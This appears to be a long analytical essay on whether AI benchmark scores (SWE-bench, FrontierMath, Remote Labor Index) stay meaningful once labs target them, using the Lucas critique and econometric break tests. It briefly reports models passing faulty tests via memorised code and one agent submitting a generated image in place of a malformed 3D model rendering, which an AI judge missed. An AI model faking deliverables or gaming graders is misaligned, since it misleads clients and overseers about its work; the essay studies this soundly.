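The jump from 38% to 88% overstates the improvement, because Epoch changed the test in between. After OpenAI noticed more errors than expected, Epoch had AI models screen the problems and mathematicians check them one by one. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that Epoch corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed 7, leaving 43. The 19 flawed problems made up 38% of the original 50, more than double the share of flawed tasks that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. If a model could not score on any of the 19, the highest possible score was 62%, and GPT-5.4 Pro had already reached three-fifths of that. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that every model scored higher on the corrected version of FrontierMath, while the rankings stayed similar.

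In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* estimated from many repeated runs that existing models could together solve at most about 70% of the problems. The later audit found errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems, so some problems probably seemed out of reach only because the answer key was wrong.

FrontierMath's Tier 4 is now saturated too. Two of its 43 problems are public. On the other 41, one model solved 40 (97.6%) and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 solved 36 (87.8%). If the two models were equally able and their results on each problem were independent, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in five. Every problem has been solved at least once by some model.

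### OpenAI's access to the problems

Targeting is an obvious suspicion with FrontierMath because OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had exclusive access to most of the problems, including 28 of the 48 unpublished ones in the original Tier 4. Epoch AI disclosed this late, and admitted in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that many of the contributing mathematicians didn't know about the arrangement.

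Because Epoch kept the other 20 problems and their solutions to itself, it could check whether access had helped. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the held-out problems. The difference is not statistically significant, but an advantage from access would have produced a higher score on the problems OpenAI could see. GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems over two runs, five of them from the held-out group.

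The scores from 2026 are stronger evidence. Claude Fable 5 reached 88% although Anthropic had no access to the private problems. Astra missed only one of the 41, so it missed at most one of the remaining held-out problems. Leaked answers can't explain that. As with the arithmetic test GSM1k, though, the comparison can't detect practice on similar problems.

Epoch's scoring allows another kind of shortcut because it does not require a proof. A model submits a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number or a formula. By the time Tier 4 launched, models had solved three of its problems, but they had relied on correct assumptions without properly justifying them. GPT-5.4 Pro appears to have solved one problem with the help of a 2011 preprint that the problem's author did not know about. Using the literature is a useful research skill, but not the one the author meant to test.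 Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote the last problem to be solved, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to his own.

### Mathematics outside the test

The gains on FrontierMath coincided with a run of new results on open problems, which require proofs. If the gains came mostly from practice on problems with short, checkable answers, they should not have carried over to open problems. Astra helped show that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, where the best previous bound was 240. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, along with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

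Earlier that month, OpenAI had released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given its model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which is about 6% of the problems posed. Mathematicians were also using AI more in their own work. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution.

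Famous proofs, however, are an uneven record of capability. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* gives several reasons, most of them from a 2026 lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao. Companies announce successes but not failures, and often leave out what the attempts cost and how much mathematicians helped. Part of a solution may also have already been in the literature. OpenAI's figure of 4,000 problems provides a denominator, which announcements usually lack.

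Adamczewski and Bloom therefore built a controlled test from 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August 2026, so the models could not have memorized a solution. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports the results for five models, each given $300 of computing per problem and required to write its proofs in Lean. Astra solved two problems, while Fable 5.1, Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five in all, at a cost of more than $220,000.

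Human graders also saw an improvement. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research problems, gave five systems ten problems in October and had 30 experts grade the anonymized proofs. Astra solved seven, and ProofCouncil, a system built on Astra, solved nine. Each solved two more than in the previous round.

These results are good evidence that the rise on FrontierMath reflected real mathematical ability, but they don't establish how much ability outside the benchmark a given score implies. A model that solves 98% of Tier 4 solved 3% of the Erdős problems on a fixed budget, and models at 83% and 88% solved none. The highest-scoring model did best, as one would expect, but two successes are too few to estimate the relation between FrontierMath scores and success on the Erdős problems, let alone test whether that relation has changed.

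### Why the histories differ

FrontierMath's privacy is probably part of the explanation. SWE-bench's tasks and their fixes come from public projects, while OpenAI was the only lab that could see most of FrontierMath's questions. Results on the held-out problems show no sign that OpenAI gained from this access.

FrontierMath also had many errors, but they are easier to correct than SWE-bench's. When an answer key is wrong, mathematicians can rework the problem and agree on a correction, as Epoch's reviewers did. It's harder to agree on what a vague problem report requires. OpenAI's two groups of reviewers differed by 49 tasks in their counts of broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro. A wrong answer key in a private test also gives models little to exploit, since the expected answer isn't public. In SWE-bench, a requirement missing from the problem report is often in the project's published code, so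 a faulty task rewards a model for having memorized that code.

Benchmark-specific effort is probably also easier on SWE-bench Verified than on FrontierMath. All of Verified's tasks come from 12 projects, so a model that learned those projects' conventions and history in detail would gain on many tasks at once, but much less on some other company's software. FrontierMath covers most branches of modern mathematics, so there is no similarly small body of material to learn. Verified looks more like the case in the earlier example where benchmark-specific effort costs 1 and broad effort costs 4, and FrontierMath looks more like the reverse. Nobody has measured either cost, and because the two benchmarks differ in all these ways at once, the comparison can't show which difference matters most.

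Lucas's argument also limits what this contrast can show. Labs had their own reasons to pursue open problems, since a famous proof attracts more attention than a benchmark score. The score and the number of proofs may therefore have risen together because labs were working towards both. A lab that cared only about the score might divide its effort differently and reach the same 97.6% with fewer discoveries.

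Programming ability may have risen as quickly as mathematical ability while SWE-bench became unable to measure it, so the contrast does not show that models improved at mathematics but not at programming. Whether maintainers would accept code that passes such tests is a separate question that requires evidence from outside the benchmark.

### Replacing benchmarks and re-estimating equations

*The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) reports that once a family of models does well on a benchmark, developers tend to use it less or not at all for later models in the family. The study covers 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used, and at least one company's models had passed 80% on 27 of them. OpenAI's table of coding results for Astra contains neither version of SWE-bench.

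Revising or replacing a benchmark resembles the way economic forecasters re-estimate their equations, a habit Lucas noticed. Epoch's revision of FrontierMath is the closest parallel. Epoch kept most of the test, corrected the errors and compared models on both versions, so readers could see how the corrections changed the scores. Replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro was more drastic. Forecasters who re-estimate an equation still have the old data on inflation and output, but there is no record of how well a new benchmark's scores predict anything.

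Replacing benchmarks frequently helps people compare current models but, like re-estimation, doesn't predict what will happen when the rewards change. OpenAI recommended Pro partly because models rarely recalled its fixes. But labs had built those models when Verified was the score everyone quoted, so the finding was weak evidence about models built after Pro replaced it. Ganhotra points out that by April 2026, OpenAI was publishing GPT-5.5's score on Pro with a note that labs had seen evidence of memorization.

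## Statistical tests of whether the relation has broken

The histories of SWE-bench and FrontierMath leave open whether the relation between score and capability changed once labs began to care about the scores. Economists have spent decades looking for similar changes in their own data. The formal tests they developed mostly found none, and economists then disagreed about whether the tests could have detected such changes.

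### What a break looks like in data

Suppose researchers could measure capability directly, and had scores and capability figures for 20 models from before a benchmark became a target and 20 from after. They could fit one straight line to all 40 models, then a separate line to each period. Two lines always fit at least as well as one. The Chow test, the usual test for a structural break at a known date, asks whether the improvement is larger than chance would explain. It computes

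F = [ (R − R₁ − R₂) / k ] / [ (R₁ + R₂) / (n − 2k) ]

R is the sum of squared errors around the single line, and R₁ and R₂ are the sums around the two separate lines. There are n models, and each line has k parameters (here 2, a level and a slope). If the relation has not changed, F is around 1. With 40 models, F then exceeds 3.3 by chance about one time in twenty.

In the earlier numerical example, targeting raised the average score by 10 points and cut the slope of capability on score from 0.8 to 0.5. A Chow test on 20 models from each period would detect this change about 90% of the time. If the slope fell by the same amount but the average score stayed the same, the test would detect the change only about 40% of the time.

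Hendry and Santos (2010), in *An Automatic Test of Super Exogeneity*, show how extreme this asymmetry can be. They simulated two economic variables over 100 periods and changed the equations after period 75. In one version, they made large changes to every coefficient but kept the long-run averages the same. A Chow test with a 1% false-alarm rate detected the change in fewer than 13% of samples. In another, they shifted only the intercepts, by five times the standard deviation of the random shocks, and the test detected the shift in nearly every sample, even when it lasted a single period.

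### Super exogeneity

A Chow test can show that a relation changed, but not that a policy change caused it. The relevant property is super exogeneity, which Engle, Hendry and Richard named in *Exogeneity* (1983). A policy variable is super exogenous for a relation if the relation stays the same when the process that generates the policy variable changes.

A small model in Marcellino and Salmon's *Robust Decision Theory and the Lucas Critique* (2002) helps to explain the idea. Firms choose y according to the policy x they expect next period, and policy depends on its own past:

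y(t+1) = γ × expected x(t+1) + noise

x(t+1) = λx(t) + noise

The best forecast of next period's policy is λx(t). An economist who compares y with the previous period's x will therefore find

y(t+1) = θx(t) + noise, where θ = λγ

If γ is 0.5 and the government lets λ fall from 0.8 to 0.4, θ falls from 0.4 to 0.2. Firms respond to expected policy as before, but the relation in the data has halved, so x is not super exogenous for θ.

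The formal definition sets two conditions on φ₁, the parameters of the relation, and φ₂, the parameters of the process that generates x. First, an economist must be able to estimate φ₁ without modelling that process, which econometricians call weak exogeneity. Second, φ₁ must stay the same when a specified class of policy changes alters φ₂, so that ∂φ₁/∂φ₂ = 0. The class has to be specified because no relation would survive every possible intervention.

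To test for super exogeneity, an economist first looks for breaks in the policy variable alone, then checks whether the relation of interest shifts at the same dates. Hendry and Santos automated this. Their program adds a separate term for each period to the policy equation, in batches because there would otherwise be more terms than observations. It then adds the significant terms to the equation for the relation of interest. If they are significant there too, the test rejects super exogeneity.

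The test requires a policy change with a known date. For AI benchmarks, the policy is the reward for a high score, which nobody records. Researchers could still look for breaks at the few dates that are public, such as February 2026, when OpenAI began recommending SWE-bench Pro.

### What economists found

For *The Lucas Critique in Practice* (1995), Ericsson and Irons compiled every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's paper and recorded the evidence each one offered. They found virtually no evidence that supported the critique. They also tested the British money-demand relation, which passed the super-exogeneity test, and reported that many other studies had found similar results for other relations. Goodhart had seen one version of British money demand fail in the early 1970s while another held, so the result may depend on which version an economist tests.

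The economists who built the models Lucas attacked mostly accepted his logic. Goutsmedt and colleagues quote Franco Modigliani, who had no objection in principle to the idea that policy can change the structure of the economy, but objected to how Lucas's followers applied it. Stanley Fischer agreed with the general point, but wrote that its empirical importance "should have been demonstrated rather than asserted".

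Alan Blinder used data to test whether a more inflationary policy had changed people's behaviour in the 1970s. If it had, the coefficients on past values in the Phillips curve should have shifted, but he found no evidence that they did. He thought the old curve failed because of supply shocks, and noted that economists got it to fit again by adding oil prices.

Lawrence Klein made a similar case with the Wharton model, a large forecasting model. In the model, an ordinary change in government spending or taxes produced the usual trade-off between inflation and unemployment, but a jump in food or fuel prices raised both. Otto Eckstein simulated six shocks in another large model and found that the energy crisis contributed most to both inflation and unemployment. He later concluded that changes in policy regime were among the minor sources of structural change.

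Klein and Eckstein were defending models they had helped to build, and their simulations took the models' coefficients as given. Such simulations can show that the events of the 1970s can be explained without the Lucas critique, but they cannot show that the coefficients would stay the same if policy changed. Blinder's test is more direct, although tests of this kind often miss changes in slope.

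AI has a counterpart to the oil-price explanation. In 2024, labs began releasing models trained to reason at length before answering, which may have changed how scores relate to useful work even if the rewards for a high score stayed the same. A Chow test would show the change as a break, and someone who knew only the test result might attribute it to targeting.

### A valid argument with a small effect

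In *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, Rudebusch (2002) asked how the critique could be correct when there was so little evidence of it in the data. He simulated an economy in which the critique was true by construction, because people looked ahead and the central bank changed its interest-rate rule by about as much as the Federal Reserve seemed to have done. He then fitted a model that ignored expectations to the simulated data and tested it for breaks, and the model showed little sign of instability.

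Rudebusch argues that a relation may look stable because the change in policy is small or because the relation depends only weakly on policy. When nobody in his theoretical model looked ahead, the coefficient linking output to its own previous value was 0.95 under every policy rule. When people relied heavily on expectations, the coefficient varied by 0.28 across three rules, or by 0.42 if the economy was also twice as sensitive to interest rates. With more moderate assumptions about expectations, it varied much less.

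Both reasons could apply to benchmarks. The rewards for a high score may have risen less than the publicity suggests, because researchers were already competing for papers and citations. Or the rewards may have risen a lot while labs hardly changed what they do, perhaps because they were already buying all the practice material they could use.

Marcellino and Salmon suggest another reason for stability. People who expect policy to change may choose a rule of behaviour that works acceptably well under many policies, so they don't need to revise it when policy changes. Similarly, a lab that expects today's popular benchmarks to be obsolete by the time its next model is ready might stick to a broad training programme. This is a theoretical possibility, and they warn against applying any such theory to real data without evidence.

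The stability that economists found may also reflect weak tests. In *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, Lindé (2001) used a model economy in which the critique mattered quantitatively and found that the super-exogeneity test could not detect it in small samples. In *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, Lubik and Surico (2006) pointed out that the Chow test assumes random errors are equally large before and after the break, but the change in Federal Reserve policy around 1980 also made the American economy less volatile. Once they allowed for this, they found that the critique mattered in both simulations and American data.

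The benchmark example has the same complication, because the variance of capability around the line rises from 20 to 50 when labs target the benchmark unevenly. Labs also release far more models each year than they used to, so a real dataset would probably contain more models from the noisier period. In that situation, the ordinary Chow test reports a break too rarely.

Estrella and Fuhrer found that some forward-looking models, designed to meet Lucas's objection, were less stable than backward-looking models that fitted the data better. The practical importance of the critique therefore has to be measured case by case. Failing to find a break is informative only if the test could have detected one of the size that matters.

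### Benchmarks that labs report and benchmarks they do not

Ho and colleagues compare benchmarks that labs report with benchmarks that labs do not report, which is the closest thing to a break test for AI benchmarks. Their comparison looks at the two groups at the same time, whereas a break test compares one benchmark before and after a change.

Models came out 0.12 units more capable on the benchmarks that labs reported than on those they didn't, a gap that may be due to chance. Ho and colleagues counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if any of eight labs had published a score on it. The nine in that group include SWE-bench Verified, FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench. The ten unreported benchmarks come from a list that includes GeoBench and a test based on the factory-building game Factorio. The comparison uses only benchmarks from 2024 or later, so it leaves out MMLU, GSM8K and GPQA Diamond,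 which labs had been quoting for longer.

Their statistical model for the score of model m on benchmark b is

score = σ( α_b (C_m − D_b) )

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the steepness of the curve. Only the difference between C and D affects the score, so separate fits to the two groups would put capability on two unrelated scales. To connect them, Ho and colleagues placed one benchmark in both groups as an anchor and fixed its difficulty and steepness. They repeated the exercise with different anchors and averaged the results.

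For each anchor, they also split the benchmarks at random 100 times. The p-values averaged 0.22, meaning random splits produced a gap at least as large as the real one about 22% of the time.

They do not say how large an effect the test could have missed, but their figures allow a rough estimate. If the gaps from random splits follow a normal distribution around zero, a p-value of 0.22 for a gap of 0.12 implies a standard deviation of 0.10 to 0.16, depending on whether the test counts gaps in both directions. The measured gap would have to be at least about 0.19 to 0.26 to be significant at the 5% level. For the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it, the true gap would have to be about 0.27 to 0.39, or six to eight months of progress at the leading models' pace.

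The ten best models in the data were within about 0.2 units of one another. A benchmark-specific gain of that size would therefore have gone undetected more often than not.

A published score is a poor sign of where a lab put its effort, so some benchmarks are probably in the wrong group, which weakens the test further. If a quarter of the benchmarks in each group belong in the other, the measured gap will be half the true one.

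The design also hides any gain that all models share, because the fit assigns the benchmark a lower D. If more capable models gain proportionally more, the fit hides that too by assigning the benchmark a higher α. Only gains that differ between models for other reasons remain, and these partly cancel when Ho and colleagues average over all models. A better statistic from the same data would be how much the gap varies between labs. If some labs had targeted the reported benchmarks much more than others, the gap should vary more between labs than it does in random splits.

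### New images and hidden test sets

Image recognition provides a cleaner comparison because researchers could rebuild the test with new images. On the ImageNet images they collected in 2019, described earlier, accuracy fell but the models' ranking stayed largely the same. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on new CIFAR-10 images.

More accurate models lost less accuracy on the new test, so each extra point on the old test came with more than one extra point on the new one. If years of competition had mainly fitted models to the quirks of the old images, each extra point would have come with less than one.

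Another 2019 study examined more than 100 machine-learning competitions on the website Kaggle. Kaggle usually divides its hidden test data into two parts. Competitors can submit models repeatedly and see their scores on the public part, while the private part determines the final ranking. The study found little evidence of substantial overfitting to the public part.

The Kaggle comparison is reassuring about repeated use of a test set, but less so about Lucas's argument. Kaggle awards prizes for the private score, so competitors who fit their models to the public data only hurt their own chances, whereas AI labs get publicity for the score that everyone can see. The two parts of a Kaggle test also come from the same source, so comparing them could not reveal whether practising for the test had raised both scores.

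### Rankings that survive when scores do not

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt concludes from this history that the main scientific product of benchmarks is rankings rather than scores. If he is right, much of the damage from targeting doesn't matter to anyone who only wants to know which model is better.

Hardt does not extend this claim to language models as they are usually compared. Their developers train them on different data, and leaderboards combine many tasks into one ranking. Combining tasks creates a problem even if nobody games the benchmarks. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks, B beats A on a third, and a leaderboard orders models by their average rank. A leads because its average rank is 1.33 and B's is 1.67. Now add two weaker models that come last on the first two tasks but finish between B and A on the third. A's average becomes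 2 and B's stays at 1.67, so B leads, although neither model has changed.

Rankings also depend on the choice of tasks. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) ranked about 55 models on different combinations of the eight language tasks in the SuperGLUE benchmark. The 70 possible sets of four tasks produced six different winners and almost 60 different orderings of the top three. Many of the models were variants of similar designs, so small differences were probably enough to reorder them. ImageNet's rankings held when the images were changed, but that is a much milder test than changing the task.

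Recent studies of language models give mixed results. In the comparison described earlier, Xiao and Cheng found almost identical rankings on original and paraphrased questions. Epoch AI's correction of FrontierMath also changed the models' scores more than their order. But *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) reports that existing benchmarks, even those meant to measure similar skills, rank language models in contradictory ways.

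They attribute much of the disagreement between benchmark rankings to unequal preparation. They propose fine-tuning every model on the same material for a benchmark before testing it, which brings the rankings from different benchmarks into closer agreement. This measures a model's potential after preparation, but a customer who uses the model as released may care more about its performance without that preparation.

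Like the earlier experiment with equal practice, this suggests that labs had prepared their models unequally, which makes scores less reliable for comparing models. It doesn't show that rewards caused the difference, since labs may have had different training data. Hardt is one of the researchers, so this is not an independent check of his view. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes him as believing that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable.

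### What stable rankings leave open

A study of rankings cannot detect a shift that changes every model's score by the same amount, however large. In the numerical example, the correlation between score and capability is 0.89 before targeting. It stays at 0.89 if every model gains 10 points, but falls to 0.71 if the gains are uneven.

Stable rankings do not rule out uneven gains either. Even if training some models more than others on a test's format had cut the correlation between score and capability to 0.71, scores on a new test in the same format could correlate almost perfectly with the old scores, because both tests would reward that training. Tests that use paraphrased questions or fresh images are examples of such new tests.

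| What labs' effort has done | Order on new items of the same kind | Order on different tasks | Scores compared with useful work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every model has gained equally | Same | Same | Too high |
| Some models have memorized items | Different | Different | Too high for those models |
| Some models have practised the format more | Same | Different | Too high for those models |

The range of models in a study also affects how stable its rankings look. In the example, capability has a standard deviation of 10 points, and so does the benchmark-specific part of the score after uneven targeting, which gives a correlation of 0.71 between score and capability. If researchers include many old and small models and the standard deviation of capability rises to 30, the correlation rises to 0.95. If they include only leading models whose capability has a standard deviation of 3, it falls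 to 0.29. A benchmark can therefore rank models well over several years of progress and still be nearly useless for choosing between the two best current models.

To detect a shift in level, researchers need to compare scores with something other than scores. In the study described earlier, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt compared them with computing power. Their regression is close to a Chow test, with a possible break in level at November 2023. Newer models scored higher at equal computing power, and most of this shift in level came from practice on the kind of task being tested, since equal practice almost removed it.

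That is the clearest statistical evidence of a break in level on any AI benchmark discussed so far, and a comparison of rankings could have missed it. But computing power is only a rough proxy for capability, and the date marks a change in how developers trained their models, not a known change in the rewards for high scores. A super-exogeneity test also requires identifying when the rewards changed and checking whether the relation moved at the same time, which nobody appears to have done.

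## Benchmark scores and performance in use

The tests described so far compare scores with other scores or with computing power. To find out whether a targeted score still means what it used to, researchers have to compare it with how well models do work that people want done. Several groups have tried this since 2025 and usually found models less useful than their scores suggested.

A gap between benchmark scores and performance in use does not by itself support the Lucas argument. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, give several reasons for such a gap. People who build benchmarks often calibrate them against earlier AI models instead of human workers, and they choose tasks that are easy to grade. Labs also sometimes train to the benchmark, as a school might teach to the SAT. Of these, only training to the benchmark is a response to rewards. A test may also leave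 out context that an employee would have, or businesses may be slow to adopt a tool that works. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) tracks 12 broad signs of economic transformation by AI, seven of which showed no evidence of it in May 2026. Slow adoption could produce that result even if every benchmark score were accurate.

Different causes would produce the same gap between benchmark scores and performance in use, which is an identification problem. A narrow test produces a gap from the day it appears, whatever labs do, but Lucas's argument predicts that the gap will widen after the benchmark becomes a target.

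Even a widening gap between benchmark scores and performance in use can mislead. Suppose a benchmark tests single steps, while a real job has ten steps that must all go right. If the steps succeed independently, a model that gets a fraction p of steps right will complete a fraction p¹⁰ of jobs.

| Score on single steps | Jobs completed | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 50 points |
| 80% | 11% | 69 points |
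| 90% | 35% | 55 points |
| 99% | 90% | 9 points |

If performance in use is always p¹⁰, where p is the benchmark score, the gap between the two widens and then almost closes as models improve, even if nobody has gamed the benchmark. It is better to test whether the relation between score and use in older models overestimates how useful newer ones are.

Agents have difficulty with long jobs in practice. *HandsOffBench* (Chua, 2026) gave agents 32 everyday projects in a simulated world with 70 web applications. The strongest model completed 31.5% of the subtasks with a minimal harness and 38.5% with a fuller one, but no model finished a whole project. Agents also did substantially worse on subtasks within a project than on the same subtasks given separately. This is a single gap measured at one point in time, and at least part of it comes from the length of the work.

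### Code that passes tests but would not be accepted

METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) provides the closest comparison to the one required for the Lucas argument. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, took fixes that five models had written for 95 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in mid-2024, to Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in late 2025. Four people who maintain three of the benchmark's projects then reviewed the fixes that had passed the tests and said whether they would merge them into the project's code. METR did not tell them which fixes came from models.

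Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had once accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its fixes accepted gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

After this adjustment, the test-based score was on average 24 points higher than the maintainers' rate. METR's error estimates leave out the uncertainty in the 68%, which is based on only 47 fixes. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between about 18 and 30 points, large even at the low end.

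Maintainers rejected some fixes for failing to solve the problem or breaking other code, and others for being badly written or ignoring the project's conventions. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, and METR thinks better prompting could correct many of these faults. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject any fix that failed the tests. This was true for 26 of the 27 issues it checked, but when OpenAI audited harder tasks, it found many tests that reject correct solutions.

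The gap widened by 9.6 points a year (standard error 5.5), as the Lucas argument would predict. METR considers this weak evidence. When METR included only models that were the best at their release, the figure fell to 4.1 points a year (standard error 12.1). In one of the three projects, scikit-learn, the gap seemed to shrink.

The widening gap can also be explained more simply by more fixes passing the tests. The number that passed rose from 30 for the oldest model to 63 for the newest, or about 28 percentage points a year. Averaged over the five models, the maintainers' adjusted rate was about 57% of the test-based score. If the rate had been exactly 57% of the score for every model, the gap would have widened by about 12 points a year. The measured widening is no larger than that, so a buyer who always discounted the score by the same proportion would not have become steadily less accurate.

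METR's estimates of time horizons look more like a break. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. The oldest model's horizon was 4 minutes when judged by the tests and 2 minutes when judged by the maintainers. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 50 minutes by the tests and 8 by the maintainers, and GPT-5's was 39 and 2. The tests therefore overstated the horizon by a factor of two for the oldest model and about 5 to 20 for the later models. But most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length, so these estimates extrapolate beyond the data, and METR draws no conclusion from them about the trend.

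Across the models in the study, performance in use improved more slowly than benchmark scores in percentage points, but at roughly the same proportional rate. The study's main weakness for the Lucas question is that only the oldest model came out before SWE-bench Verified, and the original SWE-bench was already public by then. One model is too few to establish how scores related to performance in use before the benchmark became a target.

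### Developers working with and without AI

METR also measured usefulness directly, by timing programmers. In a trial between February and June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI, according to the blog post *AI Made Developers 19% Slower. Then December Happened* (2026). The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. This surprised METR and other experts because the leading models of the time could solve 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own.

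METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) reports estimates from both.

| Developers | Trial | Change in time per task when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original group | Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 who returned | From August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits | From August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR regards the newer estimates as unreliable because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers declined to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30–50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

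Other problems affected the tasks that developers did submit. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of the tasks they had to do that way. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, so they could not say how long a task had taken.

The missing people and tasks are mostly those that developers expected AI to help most, so METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to account for these gaps and estimates a speed-up of about 20%, using assumptions deliberately chosen to favour a large effect. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that recent models materially speed developers up, unlike those of early 2025.

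AI slowed developers down in the first trial and probably helped them in the second. It is hard to say whether this change was faster or slower than the rise in benchmark scores, because time saved and tasks solved have no common scale. A modest improvement in an agent's success rate can also turn a loss of time into a gain. Suppose it takes 20 minutes to instruct an agent and check its work, and a successful attempt saves an hour. The developer then loses 2 minutes on the average task at a success rate of 30%, but gains 10 minutes at 50%. The developers may also have become better at using the tools.

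Whatever the exact size of the effect, the trials don't show that benchmark scores rose while usefulness failed to improve. The 2025 result alone might have suggested that, and people still quote it without the follow-up.

### Freelance projects

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* measures whether agents can do paid freelance work from start to finish. It contains 240 projects collected from freelancers on the website Upwork, including architectural drawings, animations, audio editing and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

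*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika 2025) reported the first results in October 2025, when the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 later reached 4.2%. The newest results, in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, are 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Fable 5. *Import AI 464* (Clark 2026) dates the improvement to July 2026 and gives the top figure as 16.1%.

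The best agent went from about 6 acceptable projects to nearly 40 in nine months. That change is far too large to be luck, but not all of it came from better models, because the test conditions changed too. The first agents had $30 per project, while the newer ones had $50, or $150 for Fable 5. The newer agents also had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and, where needed, a powerful graphics processor. A second AI agent criticized each piece of work, and the agent that produced it made revisions until the critic approved it or the money ran out. Customers can buy many of these improvements too, so they add to real usefulness, but they make it hard to tell how much the models themselves improved.

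Benchmark scores rose more steadily than the automation rate, which barely moved at first and then rose sharply. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. Here, performance in use appears to have caught up with benchmark scores, although a steady gain in ability can look sudden when scores on a test start near zero.

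The index can't yet show whether the relation between benchmark scores and performance in use has changed. Most of the early agents completed between two and six projects, so the differences between them were mostly noise. Nobody could have estimated from those results how much the automation rate should rise with a model's benchmark scores, which leaves no baseline for comparison.

The Center for AI Safety tried to automate the grading with an AI judge. Its researchers adjusted the judge until it accepted about the same share of four earlier models' work as human evaluators did, 3.3%. That agreement did not hold when they applied the judge to two newer models.

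| Models | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models, used to adjust the judge | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models well (a correlation of 0.90 with the human ranking), but it overstated the newer models' success by a factor of two to three. The Center for AI Safety attributes the overstatement to the judge's weakness at operating professional software. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 produced a malformed 3D model and submitted a good-looking picture from an image generator in place of a rendering of it, a substitution that a judge would notice only by opening the 3D file.

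The Lucas critique would lead us to expect this pattern from a relation estimated on earlier models, but there is no sign that any lab trained its models to score well with this judge. The new test conditions may have contributed, because work that an AI critic has approved is likely to score well with an AI judge that misses similar flaws, even if a human client would reject it.

In OpenAI's GDPval, which has a related purpose, experts compare a model's finished work with that of a professional in the same occupation. OpenAI also tried an automatic grader, which agreed with experts about 5 percentage points less often than experts agreed with one another. As the Center for AI Safety notes, OpenAI concluded that the grader was "not a full substitute" for experts. The Remote Labor Index result is another reason for caution, because a grader that agrees with people about one generation of models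 may not agree with them about the next.

GDPval can provide a series of scores over time, since successive models can attempt the same tasks. Its tasks are closer to ordinary work than those in most benchmarks, but it still measures performance under test conditions. To show whether performance in use has kept pace with GDPval scores, researchers would have to study what happens when employers rely on the models for the same kinds of work.

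### Research tasks inside OpenAI

An AI company can observe its own staff's daily use of agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates how often agents complete tasks the company's researchers give them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share agents completed without human intervention rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

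Coding agents' success rates varied widely by type of task. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated the rate at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. These estimates cover August to mid-October.

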